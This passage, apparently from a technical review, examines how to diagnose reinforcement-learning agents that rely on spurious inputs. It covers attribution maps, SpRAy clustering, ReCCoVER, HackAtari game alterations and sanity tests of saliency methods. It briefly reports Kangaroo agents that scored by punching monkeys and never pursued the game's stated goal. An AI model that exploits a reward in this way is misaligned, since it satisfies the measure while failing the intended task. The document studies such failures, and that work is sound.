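A map that looks odd can be just as hard to interpret. Greydanus and colleagues had a Pong agent that beat the built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. Watching it play, they thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top. But as the ball approached, the maps highlighted little except the agent's own paddle, "not even the ball". The researchers inferred that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that worked because the game was deterministic, and that it had overfitted to this opponent. That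 explanation may be right, and it fits the later findings, but they did not test the agent against another opponent. The ball may also have looked less important than it was because the agent had memory, which is a problem for blur maps discussed earlier.

### Repairing the Pong agents

Delfosse and colleagues repaired the decision-tree agent by deleting the opponent from its list of objects and retraining it. The new agent could play whether or not the opponent was visible. It scored 17.5 in the ordinary game, compared with 17.2 before the repair, a difference well within the variation between runs. The researchers had also deleted other inputs, such as colors, so removing the opponent was not the only change.

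This repair is easy when an agent receives each object separately. For a pixel-based agent, the developer would have to paint the opponent out of every frame. Deleting an input also prevents the agent from using it legitimately. That did little harm in Pong, because an agent can win with steep shots that the opponent struggles to reach, but it could do more harm in a game where the agent has to respond to its opponent.

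Another repair was to leave the opponent in view and give the agent an extra reward for keeping its paddle close to the ball's height. Delfosse and colleagues introduced this reward mainly to speed up learning, since a random player wins a point only about once every 2,200 steps. With the extra reward, an agent just starting to learn won a point about every 820 steps. The researchers also observed that the resulting agents did not rely on the opponent.

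Neuwirth and Riley increased the ball's diameter from 2 pixels to 6 because they suspected that a more visible ball could serve the same purpose as a paddle that always follows it. The resulting agent outperformed all their others and played well enough to compete with a person. This result and the flickering ball in the Atari version both suggest that agents come to rely on the opponent's paddle partly because the ball is a poor signal. If so, a developer who finds a spurious input should also check whether the agent can easily detect the right one.

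### Which spurious inputs a map can show

The hint pixels were easy to find on an attribution map because they occupied their own part of the frame and a sound policy would not use them. Other spurious inputs lack one or both of these properties.

| Spurious input | Own region of the image? | Legitimate use? | What a map can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint pixels in an Atari game | Yes | None | That the agent relies on them |
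| Source tag on horse photographs | Yes | None | That the classifier relies on it |
| Opponent's paddle as a guide to the ball's height | Yes | Aiming away from the opponent | That the paddle matters, but not what for |
| Color of the bricks in Breakout | No, it shares pixels with their shape and layout | None, if only the layout matters | That the bricks matter, but not which property |

In the Breakout example, from the study by Beylier and colleagues described earlier, the maps showed that some agents relied heavily on the bricks, but only recoloring the bricks showed that those agents depended on the color. Beylier and colleagues also warn that scoring objects one at a time can obscure relations such as distances and velocities. In the Pong decision tree, the decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles, which isn't located at any one pixel.

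People can still miss a spurious input that has its own region. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the source tag in a widely used benchmark of 9,963 images, where nobody had noticed it for almost a decade. Someone who sees a bright corner in a heat map still has to check what is there and realize that it has nothing to do with horses.

When the input has a legitimate use, a more specific perturbation can help show how the agent uses it. A developer could move the opponent's paddle up by 20 pixels in the frame and record how the agent's own movement changes. An agent that uses the opponent to find the ball should move up too, while one that uses the opponent to aim should still meet the ball, perhaps with a different part of its paddle. A blur only hides the paddle's position, so it distinguishes the two uses less clearly.

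### Grouping maps to find different strategies

A developer can inspect only a few maps by hand, and these may not include the decisions in which the agent used a spurious input. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a partly automated search called spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy:

1. Make a relevance map for every input in a large collection.
2. Shrink the maps to the same size and shape.
3. Group similar maps with spectral clustering, which finds groups from the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix of similarities.
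4. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues, which indicates well-separated groups, and examine what the maps in each group have in common.

SpRAy found four strategies in the horse classifier. One detected a horse and rider, and another detected hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. The other two detected the source tag, one in upright images and one in wide images.

SpRAy also led the researchers to a spurious input that they were not looking for and had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 of the benchmark's categories. A neural network was recognizing airplanes partly from the padding that the software had added to make each image square. The padding repeated the pixels at the image's border, which in airplane pictures were usually plain blue sky. Changing the padding method changed the network's output considerably, which confirmed that the padding mattered.

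SpRAy groups maps by where the relevance falls, regardless of what is there. This is probably why the source tag appeared as two strategies, since resizing images of different shapes puts the tag in different places. The limitation could be more serious for game agents, because objects in games move. Maps of an agent that always follows its opponent's paddle would vary with the paddle's height and might not form a single group. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to Atari Pinball and Breakout, but the models that relied on the source tag and the padding were both image classifiers.

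### Adding up relevance by object

If the program knows where each object is, it can add up the relevance on that object in every frame, wherever it moves. Lapuschkin and colleagues did this for a Breakout agent, with a correction for the object's size:

relative relevance = (relevance on object / relevance in frame) × (area of frame / area of object)

An object that covers 1% of the frame and receives 10% of the relevance scores 10, and the average for the frame is 1. The researchers saved the agent at 200 stages of training and gave each version the same 500 frames, so the differences came from the network, not the situations. They repeated this for six training runs. Relevance rose first on the ball and then on the paddle. After about 40 to 50 stages, it also rose on the gaps at the sides of the brick wall, as the agent learned to tunnel through and bounce the ball along the top. Gradient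 maps of the same agents did not highlight the gaps at all, so a developer who used only gradients would not have seen this change in strategy.

Beylier and colleagues extended the approach to several kinds of agent and combined it with tests of behavior. Their Breakout results help explain where unwanted reliance on an input comes from. All the agents soon shifted their relevance from the bricks and score display to the ball and paddle, before their scores improved much. The DQN and QR-DQN agents later shifted it back to the bricks. Both algorithms store past experiences in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly, so the researchers retrained them with buffers holding between 100 and 1 million experiences. The share of relevance on the bricks rose from about 25% with small buffers to about 60% with large ones. DQN agents with smaller buffers also coped better when the bricks changed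 color, though the effect was weaker for QR-DQN. The researchers trained only three agents per setting, but the results suggest that a developer could reduce some unwanted reliance by changing a training setting, without removing any input.

Beylier and colleagues also used their method on a simulated arm that had to press whichever of four buttons matched a display. The buttons never moved, and the agents' decisions depended more on the arm's sensed position than on vision. In agents trained with buttons that shifted by 10 centimeters, the method assigned significantly more relevance to the sight of the buttons (p = 0.009). The researchers take this as evidence that the original agents had overfitted to a redundant cue. However, the comparison is indirect because they trained new agents instead of moving the buttons for the original ones. The new agents also performed much worse (an average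 score of −4.5 against 76.4). Gradient maps showed an inconclusive difference in the same direction.

Averages can hide a spurious input that the agent relies on only occasionally. If the input received 80% of the relevance in 2% of frames and none in the rest, its average share would be 1.6%. Beylier and colleagues used 50 frames for each profile, and a random sample of that size would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of containing none of the affected frames. Clustering a much larger set of maps would be more likely to find them.

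Totals can also make an agent seem to rely on an input when it doesn't. In a custom version of Pong, gradient and blur maps placed more relevance on the agent's displayed score than relevance propagation did. Beylier and colleagues suggest that this may have been spillover from the agent's paddle when it was near the top of the screen. Doubling the size of the ball raised its share of the relevance even in agents that had not yet learned anything. A large share on one object is therefore weak evidence by itself. A difference between two agents on the same frames is more informative, especially if several attribution methods show it.

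In one version of the custom game, the researchers added a ball that earned no reward. The attributions still gave it some relevance, and in a test where the agents could reach only one of the two balls, they sometimes went for the unrewarded one. The ball may have distracted the agents, but they may also have been using it as a cue to the rewarded ball's height. Both balls started at the same point and moved in the same horizontal direction but opposite vertical directions, so the height of one indicated the height of the other, at least until they reached a paddle.

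The opponent's paddle raises the same problem in this game as in the Atari version, because the program keeps it level with the rewarded ball. During training, relevance shifted from the displayed scores to the ball, then to the opponent's paddle and finally to the agents' own paddles. These relevance totals do not show whether the agents used the opponent's paddle to aim or to find the ball. The researchers tested which ball the agents preferred and whether swapping the balls' colors made a difference, but neither test distinguishes these uses.

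## Testing a diagnosis by changing the environment

To find out how an agent uses an input, such as the opponent's paddle in Pong, a developer has to form a hypothesis, predict how the agent would behave in a different situation if the hypothesis were true, and test the prediction by creating that situation.

### From a heat map to a claim that can fail

Researchers used to do this rarely. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map. In 11 of them, they found 46 claims about agents based on these maps. In all 46, researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behavior. Only 3 came with any further evidence. In one of these cases, researchers suspected that a Pac-Man agent had memorized its route, so they added a pellet beside the route, and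 the agent didn't eat it. The survey ends in 2019, and researchers did test their interpretations of maps in some later studies, including the CoinRun work described earlier.

Atrey and colleagues also found claims that seemed to them impossible to disprove, such as the claim that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Their judgment seems too strict, because we can test the claim once we work out what it implies about the agent's behavior. If the agent takes divers for enemies, it should fire at both, and replacing a diver with an enemy should hardly change its action values.

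They recommend writing each claim in a fixed form that spells out such consequences:

{these objects} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {this representation}, resulting in {this behavior}

Suppose someone infers from salient bricks that a Breakout agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel through the wall, and that this makes it hit the ball towards the tunnel. If so, moving the tunnel should move the bright area on the saliency map, and the agent should aim at the new place. The claim that "the agent focuses on the tunnel" is too vague to give these predictions. The inference from salience to what the agent has learned is a hypothesis to test, since many different representations could make the same objects salient.

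### Changing the game's state instead of its pixels

A game stores its state as numbers, such as the positions of objects and the score, and draws each frame from them. Blurring or painting over part of a frame changes the drawing but not the numbers. The result may be a picture the game could never draw, and the network's response to it may be weak evidence of how the agent plays.

Changing the stored numbers avoids this. If a tester moves the ball in the game's memory, the game draws it properly in its new place, keeps it moving in later frames and applies the usual rules when it hits something, so the tester can watch what the agent does over hundreds of steps. A ball painted elsewhere in only one frame jumps back in the next. A change of state also matches the claim more closely, because moving the bricks produces a tunnel in a different place, while blurring them produces neither a tunnel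 nor a wall.

A change of state can still affect more than the tester intended, which Atrey and colleagues call a "fat-hand" intervention, a borrowed term. For example, teleporting the player to test its response to one enemy also changes its distance from all the others. Atrey and colleagues prefer changes that preserve the concept being tested, such as mirroring the screen, which leaves a tunnel intact.

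The tester needs a game that allows such edits. Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games with adjustable settings. They warn that repeated changes would work less well on agents with memory, because their memory of one change may affect how they respond to the next.

### Three claims about Breakout and Amidar

Atrey and colleagues trained agents on Breakout and Amidar, watched them play with saliency maps, and turned what they saw into three claims.

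In Breakout, researchers shifted all the bricks sideways, including the tunnel. An agent that recognized tunnels should have produced a similar bright patch on the attribution map wherever the tunnel was. Instead, the patch became fainter when the bricks moved left and brighter when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern. This counts against a general ability to recognize tunnels. It doesn't show that the agent never aimed at one, because the researchers measured the map's brightness, not where the ball went. An agent that always digs in the same place could aim at that tunnel without responding to any other.

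Amidar resembles Pac-Man: the player has to cover every passage of a maze while avoiding enemies. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. Amidar is deterministic, so the researchers hypothesized that the agent had memorized a route and was using the score to tell how far along it was. They altered the score in four ways:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
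- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it at one value for the whole game
- starting it at 3,000 and counting down by 1 to 20 per step

All four changes affected the agent's total reward, usually because the agent died early, and the resets and random numbers degraded its play. But the score's brightness on the map stayed close to the original throughout. For the object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. According to the paper's text, all but one of these correlations are insignificant, but its appendix shows only one insignificant correlation (p = 0.20). All of them are weak, and the highest accounts for less than 8% of the variation.

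The maps correctly showed that the score mattered, but not which changes to it would make the agent play worse. The experiment confirmed only part of the hypothesis. The agent clearly depended on the score display, but it had never seen a score that jumped about at random, and it might have played badly just because the display looked strange.

The last claim was that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies, which seemed brighter on the maps. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its brightness was inconsistent across the five enemies. One enemy was brighter when it was closer (r = −0.275, p < 10⁻¹⁷). But when the researchers moved the enemies closer or farther away, the correlation for that enemy shrank to −0.028, and none of the five correlations was significant. The enemy's brightness in ordinary play may have depended on something that varied with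 its distance, perhaps its position in the maze. The agent may still have avoided nearby enemies, since this experiment also measured the map and not the agent's behavior.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for exploring what an agent might be doing but cannot explain it without further tests.

### ReCCoVER: comparing the agent with policies that lack a feature

To rule out that an agent failed only because the change made the task harder, ReCCoVER, the method of Gajcin and Dusparic, gives the same altered task to policies that learned without some of the agent's inputs. It applies to agents that receive a list of features and has five steps:

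1. Choose critical states, defined as states with a higher value V(s) than any state the agent can reach in one action. They often come just before a reward.
2. Train a policy for each chosen subset of the features. A single network learns all of them. In each training episode, the program picks a subset, sets the other features to zero and tells the network which ones it kept.
3. Starting from a critical state, set one feature to a different value. Keep only the changes that lead to a rare state, where a state that appears n times in the agent's records has a novelty of 1/√n, or 1 if it never appears.
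4. Run the agent in each altered environment for a few steps, then run the subset policies in the same environment.
5. Flag the state if the agent earns much less than one of the subset policies.

If the change makes the goal unreachable, every policy fails and ReCCoVER flags nothing. If a policy without access to one feature succeeds where the agent fails, the task was still possible, and the agent's access to that feature is probably related to the failure.

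Gajcin and Dusparic tested ReCCoVER on agents they had deliberately confused, so they knew what it should find. In one environment, a taxi picks up a passenger on a 5 × 5 grid and drives to a destination. They added a description of the passenger that correlated with the destination, and scrambled the destination feature during training so that the agent had to rely on the description. ReCCoVER found 16 critical states and tried an average of 8.81 altered environments for each. It flagged 4 states, one for each possible destination, in which the taxi was about to drop off its passenger. In the altered environments for those states, a policy that saw everything except the description did much better. ReCCoVER flagged none of the states in which the taxi was about to pick someone up, where the destination doesn't matter yet.

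In the other environment, the agent drives behind another car towards a traffic light. It had learned to copy the car and ignore the light. ReCCoVER found two critical states and flagged the one at the light. When the light was red but the car in front drove on, the agent followed it, while a policy without access to the front car's action stopped. That policy would not suit the whole journey, because the agent needs to know what the car in front is doing to avoid hitting it, so the right repair was to ignore the front car's action only at a red light.

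The researchers retrained both agents to use the right features in the flagged situations, and ReCCoVER then found no confusion. This is modest evidence for the traffic agent, because the retrained agent had only one critical state to check. The definition of a critical state can also miss important decisions. An agent that narrowly avoids a crash on its way to a reward usually reaches states of higher value afterwards, so the near miss would not count as critical.

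The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of features. With N features of M values each, there are N × M possible changes per critical state and 2ᴺ feature subsets. For 20 features of 10 values, that is 200 changes and over a million subsets. Even the taxi environment has 32 possible subsets and the traffic environment has 64, which Gajcin and Dusparic cut by hand to 4 and 3. A developer needs some idea of which features might be spurious to make such a cut. An attribution could provide this, and ReCCoVER would then test the attribution. Gajcin and Dusparic call their work exploratory, and they also inspected the flagged environments by hand to decide where the agent should use different features.

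A more recent experiment makes the same comparison with the spurious features known in advance. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two agents that learned to balance a pole on a cart. One received the 4 features that matter plus 8 that correlated with the best action during training, and the other received only the 4. When noise replaced the 8 extra features, the agent that had relied on them did badly. The other agent still succeeded, which showed that the task was no harder than before.

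### Making the games easier

ReCCoVER's comparison is impractical for agents that play from pixels, because pixels are hard to divide into a short list of features. Blüml and colleagues instead rule out added difficulty by making Atari games easier for people, or at least no harder. They extended HackAtari, the collection of altered games that includes Pong with a lazy opponent, and tested agents trained with six algorithms on 17 of the games. The appendix lists 32 alterations for these games, although the main text gives 30 in one place.

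Their measure compares each score with random play on the same version of the game:

change = [(new score − new random score) − (old score − old random score)] / |old score − old random score|

A change of −100% means the agent has become no better than random play. Blüml and colleagues selected one alteration in each of 15 games for closer study. Their formula, applied to the scores in their appendix, gives a loss of more than half the advantage over random play in 14 games for DQN agents, 13 each for PPO and i-DQN, 12 for MDQN and 10 for IMPALA. C51 agents were available for only 10 of the games and lost more than half their advantage in 8.

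| Game and alteration | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or falling coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Boxing: player colored red | −3 → −1 | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Pong: lazy opponent | −15 → −12 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
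| Asterix: different character | 1,358 → 20,384 | 10,212 → 3,812 | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 |
| StarGunner: no mountains | 2,436 → 2,937 | 59,269 → 50,838 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 |

There were exceptions. IMPALA's average over all the altered games stayed above expert human level, and in Pong it lost only about a tenth of its advantage over random play. Its large gain in Asterix partly reflects a difference in scoring, since the score for random play also rose, from 219 to 2,063.

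The details of an alteration can matter as much as the algorithm. Blüml and colleagues also tested a version of Freeway in which the cars stopped in a different place from the version in the table, apparently at the edge of the screen. In this second version PPO scored 39 and IMPALA 11, the reverse of their order in the table. Testing only one version would have led to the wrong conclusion about which agent copes better with stationary traffic.

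The researchers also tested agents that receive processed images or lists of objects instead of raw pixels. Color changes had little effect on these agents, but most gameplay changes still lowered their scores considerably. Agents that choose actions with decision trees did best, losing less than 30% of their score in 9 of the 15 games.

### How people did on the easier games

In the human experiment, each participant learned one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the altered version for 15. The main text gives the number of participants as 134, but according to the appendix, 160 people completed the study and the researchers kept 128 after exclusions. Average scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in BankHeist, where the alteration added police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man.

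Blüml and colleagues nevertheless describe all 15 alterations as simplifications. The new Ms. Pac-Man maze does not meet their own definition, which requires people to do at least as well as before. People lost 37% of their advantage over random play in the new maze. The agents lost far more, between 67% and 98%, but this result does not show that they failed at an easier game. The researchers suggest that the participants may have been tired, or may have learned a safe path that did not work in the new maze. The second explanation would mean that the people had overfitted as well.

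The rises are also less conclusive than they look. Everyone played the original game first, so some of the improvement could be due to practice, and no group played the original twice for comparison. The sample instruction page in the appendix tells participants in advance how the game will change, but an agent trained on pixels can't be given such instructions. The groups were small, with as few as 8 people per game. These problems hardly matter for games such as Freeway, where stationary cars are obviously easier to avoid, but they matter more for Pong, where the average rose only from −15.2 to −12.2 and the confidence intervals overlap widely.

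A change that makes a game easier for people can also remove the agent's source of points. In the original HackAtari experiments, Delfosse and colleagues trained new agents on the altered versions of other games as a control, as they did for Pong.

| Game and alteration | Trained and tested on the original | Trained on the original, tested on the altered game | Trained and tested on the altered game |
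|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Freeway: all cars one color | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

The recovery in Boxing, Freeway and Ms. Pac-Man shows that the altered games are learnable, so the original agents failed because of what they had learned. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, even agents that had never played the original scored nothing, so the fall to zero is poor evidence of reliance on a spurious input. Delfosse and colleagues found that Kangaroo agents earned their points by punching monkeys, which gave 4.5 times as many points as the game's stated goal of rescuing the baby kangaroo. Removing the monkeys took away these points, and the baby was apparently too far away for an untrained agent to find. When the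 researchers also let agents start on random floors, some closer to the baby, the agents learned to reach it. The original agents had learned what the reward encouraged, so the fault in Kangaroo lies more in the reward than in the inputs they used.

The Kangaroo result shows that Blüml and colleagues go too far when they interpret the general pattern as proof that agents consistently learn shortcuts, "selecting the right actions for the wrong reasons". The wider finding that agents cope badly with small changes is solid, and in October 2026 *JAXtari* still cited failures of this kind as a reason to consider the Atari games far from solved.

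### Reliance on an input or confusion by a strange one

A fall in score shows that the agent's behavior depends in some way on what the tester changed. If the score falls when the opponent in Pong is hidden, for example, the agent may have been using the opponent to choose its actions, or the unfamiliar image may have disrupted its network.

Suppose the tester covers the arrow beside the cart's road with a purple sheet. A policy that relies on the arrow then drops to chance, about 50%. A policy that uses only the target could drop just as far if the sheet disrupts the part of its network that locates the target. Two further tests can distinguish these policies.

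| Test | Policy that relies on the arrow | Policy that the purple sheet disrupts |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the arrow with the sheet | About 50% correct | About 50% correct |
| Hang the sheet on a fence post instead | Little change | Probably a similar fall |
| Make the arrow always point away from the target | 0% correct | Little change |

Hanging the sheet on a post serves as a control, since it is just as strange but leaves the arrow unchanged. Reversing the arrow introduces nothing unfamiliar, because the policy has seen arrows pointing both ways. It also allows a more specific prediction, since a policy that follows the arrow should make a particular mistake every time. Confusion might reduce a policy's performance to chance, but we would not expect it to make performance worse than chance.

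By this standard, recoloring the player in Boxing is a weak test. Many of these agents see the game in grayscale, so turning the player red gives it an unfamiliar brightness. An agent may also need the difference in brightness to tell its player from the opponent, which would be a sensible use of color. Swapping the two boxers' usual colors would at least avoid new shades.

Changing the environment by degrees can also help. Blüml and colleagues moved the shields in Space Invaders sideways, which players often don't notice. The DQN agents' score fell from 4,173 to 1,314 after a shift of 1 pixel and to 475 after a shift of 3. Only the shields' position had changed, so these agents seem to have depended on exactly where the shields stood. PPO's score did not fall after a shift of 1 pixel and fell only from 1,406 to 1,158 after a shift of 3. A tester who controls the training can instead vary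 how often the spurious input agrees with the right action, as *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) does with cues in the prompts of language-model agents.

ReCCoVER rules out a harder task as the cause of an agent's failure more convincingly than it rules out confusion caused by unfamiliar states. With Gajcin and Dusparic's novelty threshold of 0.9, it keeps only states that appear at most once in the agent's records. These states may not be equally unfamiliar to every policy in the comparison. When the taxi's destination no longer matches the passenger's description, a policy that never receives the description gets no unusual input. The agent's failure therefore shows that the description affected it, but not that the agent was using the description as a stand-in for the destination. The tester could check this by seeing whether the taxi drops its passenger where the description suggests or behaves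 erratically.

A failure can come from an input that the tester didn't change. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau (2025) studies policy confounding, in which an agent's habits create correlations that hold only on its usual paths. For example, an agent that always collects a key before reaching a door can ignore whether it has the key, because being at the door implies that it does. If a tester puts it at the door without the key, it will fail because it relies on its location. If the Amidar agent did memorize a route, its use of the score would be another example. Suau finds that training with the advantage function reduces this problem and improves performance away from the agent's usual paths.

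### Using a repair as a test

If a diagnosis is correct, a repair based on it should work. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that takes a book from a shelf. It should pull the book out horizontally, or vertically if another book is stacked on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls occurred with a white background. When the robot saw that background, it often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, causing the top book to fall, and it succeeded in only 44% of trials.

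One diagnostic method, Demo-SCORE, compared failed runs with successful ones and attributed the failures to the stacked book, which was present when the robot failed. Another, Cupid, searched for the demonstrations that had caused the failures and identified horizontal pulls in front of a white background. After the researchers rebalanced the demonstrations based on Cupid's diagnosis, the success rate rose to 84%. This supports that diagnosis, although rebalancing might also help for other reasons. A stricter test would compare this rebalancing with an equally large change to the demonstrations based on Demo-SCORE's diagnosis.

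### When the score does not fall

An input can matter even if changing it leaves the score unchanged. The agent may recover from a bad decision later in the game, or the tester may have tried too few states. The agent may also use other inputs in place of the changed one, which is the problem that Shapley values address. For example, a policy that follows the majority of three matching arrows would turn the same way if any one of them were reversed. ReCCoVER changes one feature at a time, so it would miss the policy's dependence on the arrows. Reversing two arrows together would reveal it, but the tester would first have to suspect that the policy uses them as a group.

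## Checking an attribution when the true reasons are unknown

Changing the environment tests one diagnosis at a time. A developer also needs to know whether the attribution method is accurate in general, because a method that often points to the wrong inputs will waste most of those tests. The true reasons for a neural network's actions are usually unknown, so researchers can't compare attribution maps with them directly. They use indirect tests instead, each of which checks for a property that an accurate map should have.

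Some substitutes test very little. Sarpong and Commey describe one that checks only whether the scores add up as the efficiency axiom requires. Shapley values always pass this test, so passing it is no evidence in their favor. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a higher standard. The scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes the inputs, and the changes must be of a kind that occurred in the model's training. Frames with pieces missing are rare in a game agent's training, so most of the tests below fall short of this standard.

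### Scrambling the network

If a map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this idea to test maps for image classifiers. They randomized the weights of the output layer, then also those of the layer below, and so on down to the first layer, drawing a new map at each stage.

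Ordinary gradient maps changed when the weights were randomized, as did maps from GradCAM, a gradient method that works on the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backprop, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Such maps are useless for debugging because a working network and a ruined one produce nearly the same picture. The researchers noticed that these maps resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained network.

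Maps can also fail in ways that are hard to see. The integrated gradients map still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers. But the ranking of its pixels from most positive to most negative lost all correlation with the original ranking almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

In another version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the digit's shape was no longer related to its label. However, the outcome depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures of two objects, only one of which determined the label, and found that Guided Backprop and ordinary gradients both passed. A result on one set of images may therefore not carry over to game frames.

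Huber and colleagues ran the layer test on DQN agents they had trained to play Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout. They made maps for 1,000 states per game with five perturbation methods: occlusion with a single-color square, the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, SARFA, RISE and LIME. RISE hides random parts of the frame many times and averages the results. LIME hides combinations of segments and fits a simple model to the agent's outputs.

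Most of the maps changed as they should. LIME's maps kept their edges, probably because the segments have the same outlines whatever scores they receive. The blur maps barely depended on the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the agent's choice of action. Using black circles instead of a blur made little difference. But scoring only the change in the chosen action, instead of the squared change over all actions, made the maps depend far more on that layer.

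Some algebra suggests why. Let Δh be the change in the last hidden layer when a region is blurred, and let W be the weights of the output layer. The blur score is then ½‖WΔh‖². If there are m actions and we replace W with independent random numbers of mean zero and variance σ², the expected score is

½ m σ² ‖Δh‖²

The regions that change the hidden layer most will therefore tend to be brightest whether the output weights are trained or random. The change in the chosen action's output is w·Δh, where w is that action's row of W. Its size and sign depend on w, so it is a better guide to what the network has learned about that action.

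Huber and colleagues use the test only to identify methods that do not work. Passing it is weak evidence that a method is correct. A method that explained the agent's worst action instead of its chosen one would also pass, because it too would depend on every layer.

### Revealing inputs in order of importance

A more demanding test checks whether the inputs with high scores affect the decision. Cheng and colleagues note in their survey that researchers commonly remove whatever an explanation marks as critical and measure how much worse the agent does. Huber and colleagues added inputs instead, because removing them is very close to how perturbation methods make their maps in the first place. Their insertion test has four steps:

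1. Hide the whole frame.
2. Uncover the 84 pixels with the highest scores, about 1.2% of the frame.
3. Run the agent on the result and record its output for the action it chose when it saw the full frame.
4. Repeat with the next 84 pixels until the whole frame is visible, then calculate the area under the curve.

If the map is accurate, the output should recover quickly and the area should be large. The researchers measured both the action value and the advantage, and hid the frame with either black or random pixels, giving four measures per game. They used maps of random numbers as a baseline.

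No method did well on every measure. SARFA was best for the advantage with black pixels in three of the games, while occlusion was often best for the action value, much of which reflects how good the state is. In Breakout, versions of LIME did best on most measures. For the advantage with random pixels, none of the five methods beat the random maps in Frostbite (0.38 at best, against 0.40) or Space Invaders (0.87 against 0.89). These differences are too small to mean anything, given how much the scores varied between states, but a useful method should have clearly beaten the random maps.

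The poor results came partly from how the methods hid regions when making their maps. Both SARFA and occlusion had used black. The researchers tried SARFA with a blur and occlusion with gray, and in Pac-Man the results reversed:

| Output measured | Map | Test with black pixels | Test with random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | SARFA, using black | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| Advantage | SARFA, using a blur | 0.23 | 1.12 |
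| Advantage | Random numbers | 0.06 | −0.22 |
| Action value | Occlusion, using black | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Action value | Occlusion, using gray | 0.32 | 2.98 |
| Action value | Random numbers | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The test is therefore partly circular, because a method scores best when the test damages the frame in the same way the method does. Methods that gray out or blur regions may also score well when the test uses random pixels, because random pixels average out to gray. The researchers also tuned the methods' settings on the insertion test by comparing 4,918 combinations, so the scores partly measure how well that tuning worked.

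A network can respond differently to black patches than to gray ones, so a map can be accurate for one color and not the other. For most Atari games, black seems more relevant because it is close to the background color, so blacking out an object resembles a game without that object. Even then, the agent's input in the early steps of the test is an almost empty screen, which never occurs in play. Huber and colleagues found that their agents sometimes gave a completely hidden frame a higher value than the original.

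The shape of a removed region can also reveal what was removed. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that this shape strongly affects the results of such tests on image classifiers. If a precise map causes the test to remove exactly the pixels of a ball, the hole shows the ball's shape and position, and a network may still be able to find the ball. The test would then underrate the map because it is precise. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that tests that delete or blur pixels often do poorly at distinguishing valid attributions from random ones, so the failures in Frostbite and Space Invaders are not unique to agents.

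Attributions can also rank features well by importance but get the direction of their effects wrong. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared estimated Shapley values for 116 of a model's internal features with the effects of changing each feature. The values correlated moderately with the size of the effect (0.256) but not with its direction (−0.054). A developer could learn from such scores that a ghost mattered, but not whether it drew the agent closer or drove it away.

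### Planting a spurious input

Researchers who plant a spurious input, such as the hint pixels in Atari games, know in advance one thing the agent might rely on. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would also help someone who did not know what to look for.

They trained image classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a background blur to the images of one class. They counted a classifier as reliant on the added signal if adding it to other images made the classifier choose that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if the rate was below 10%. They then compared maps using a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. The results for the tag on the hand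 X-rays were:

| Comparison | Gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|
| Reliant classifier's map of a tagged image, compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.65 to 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound classifier's map of a tagged image, compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.46 to 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Both classifiers' maps of an untagged image, compared with each other | 0.35 to 0.39 | 0.75 |

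The maps highlighted the tag when the classifier relied on it, but they highlighted it only somewhat less when the classifier ignored it. A highlighted tag by itself is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relied on it. The methods worked poorly for the background blur, even when the researchers knew where to look.

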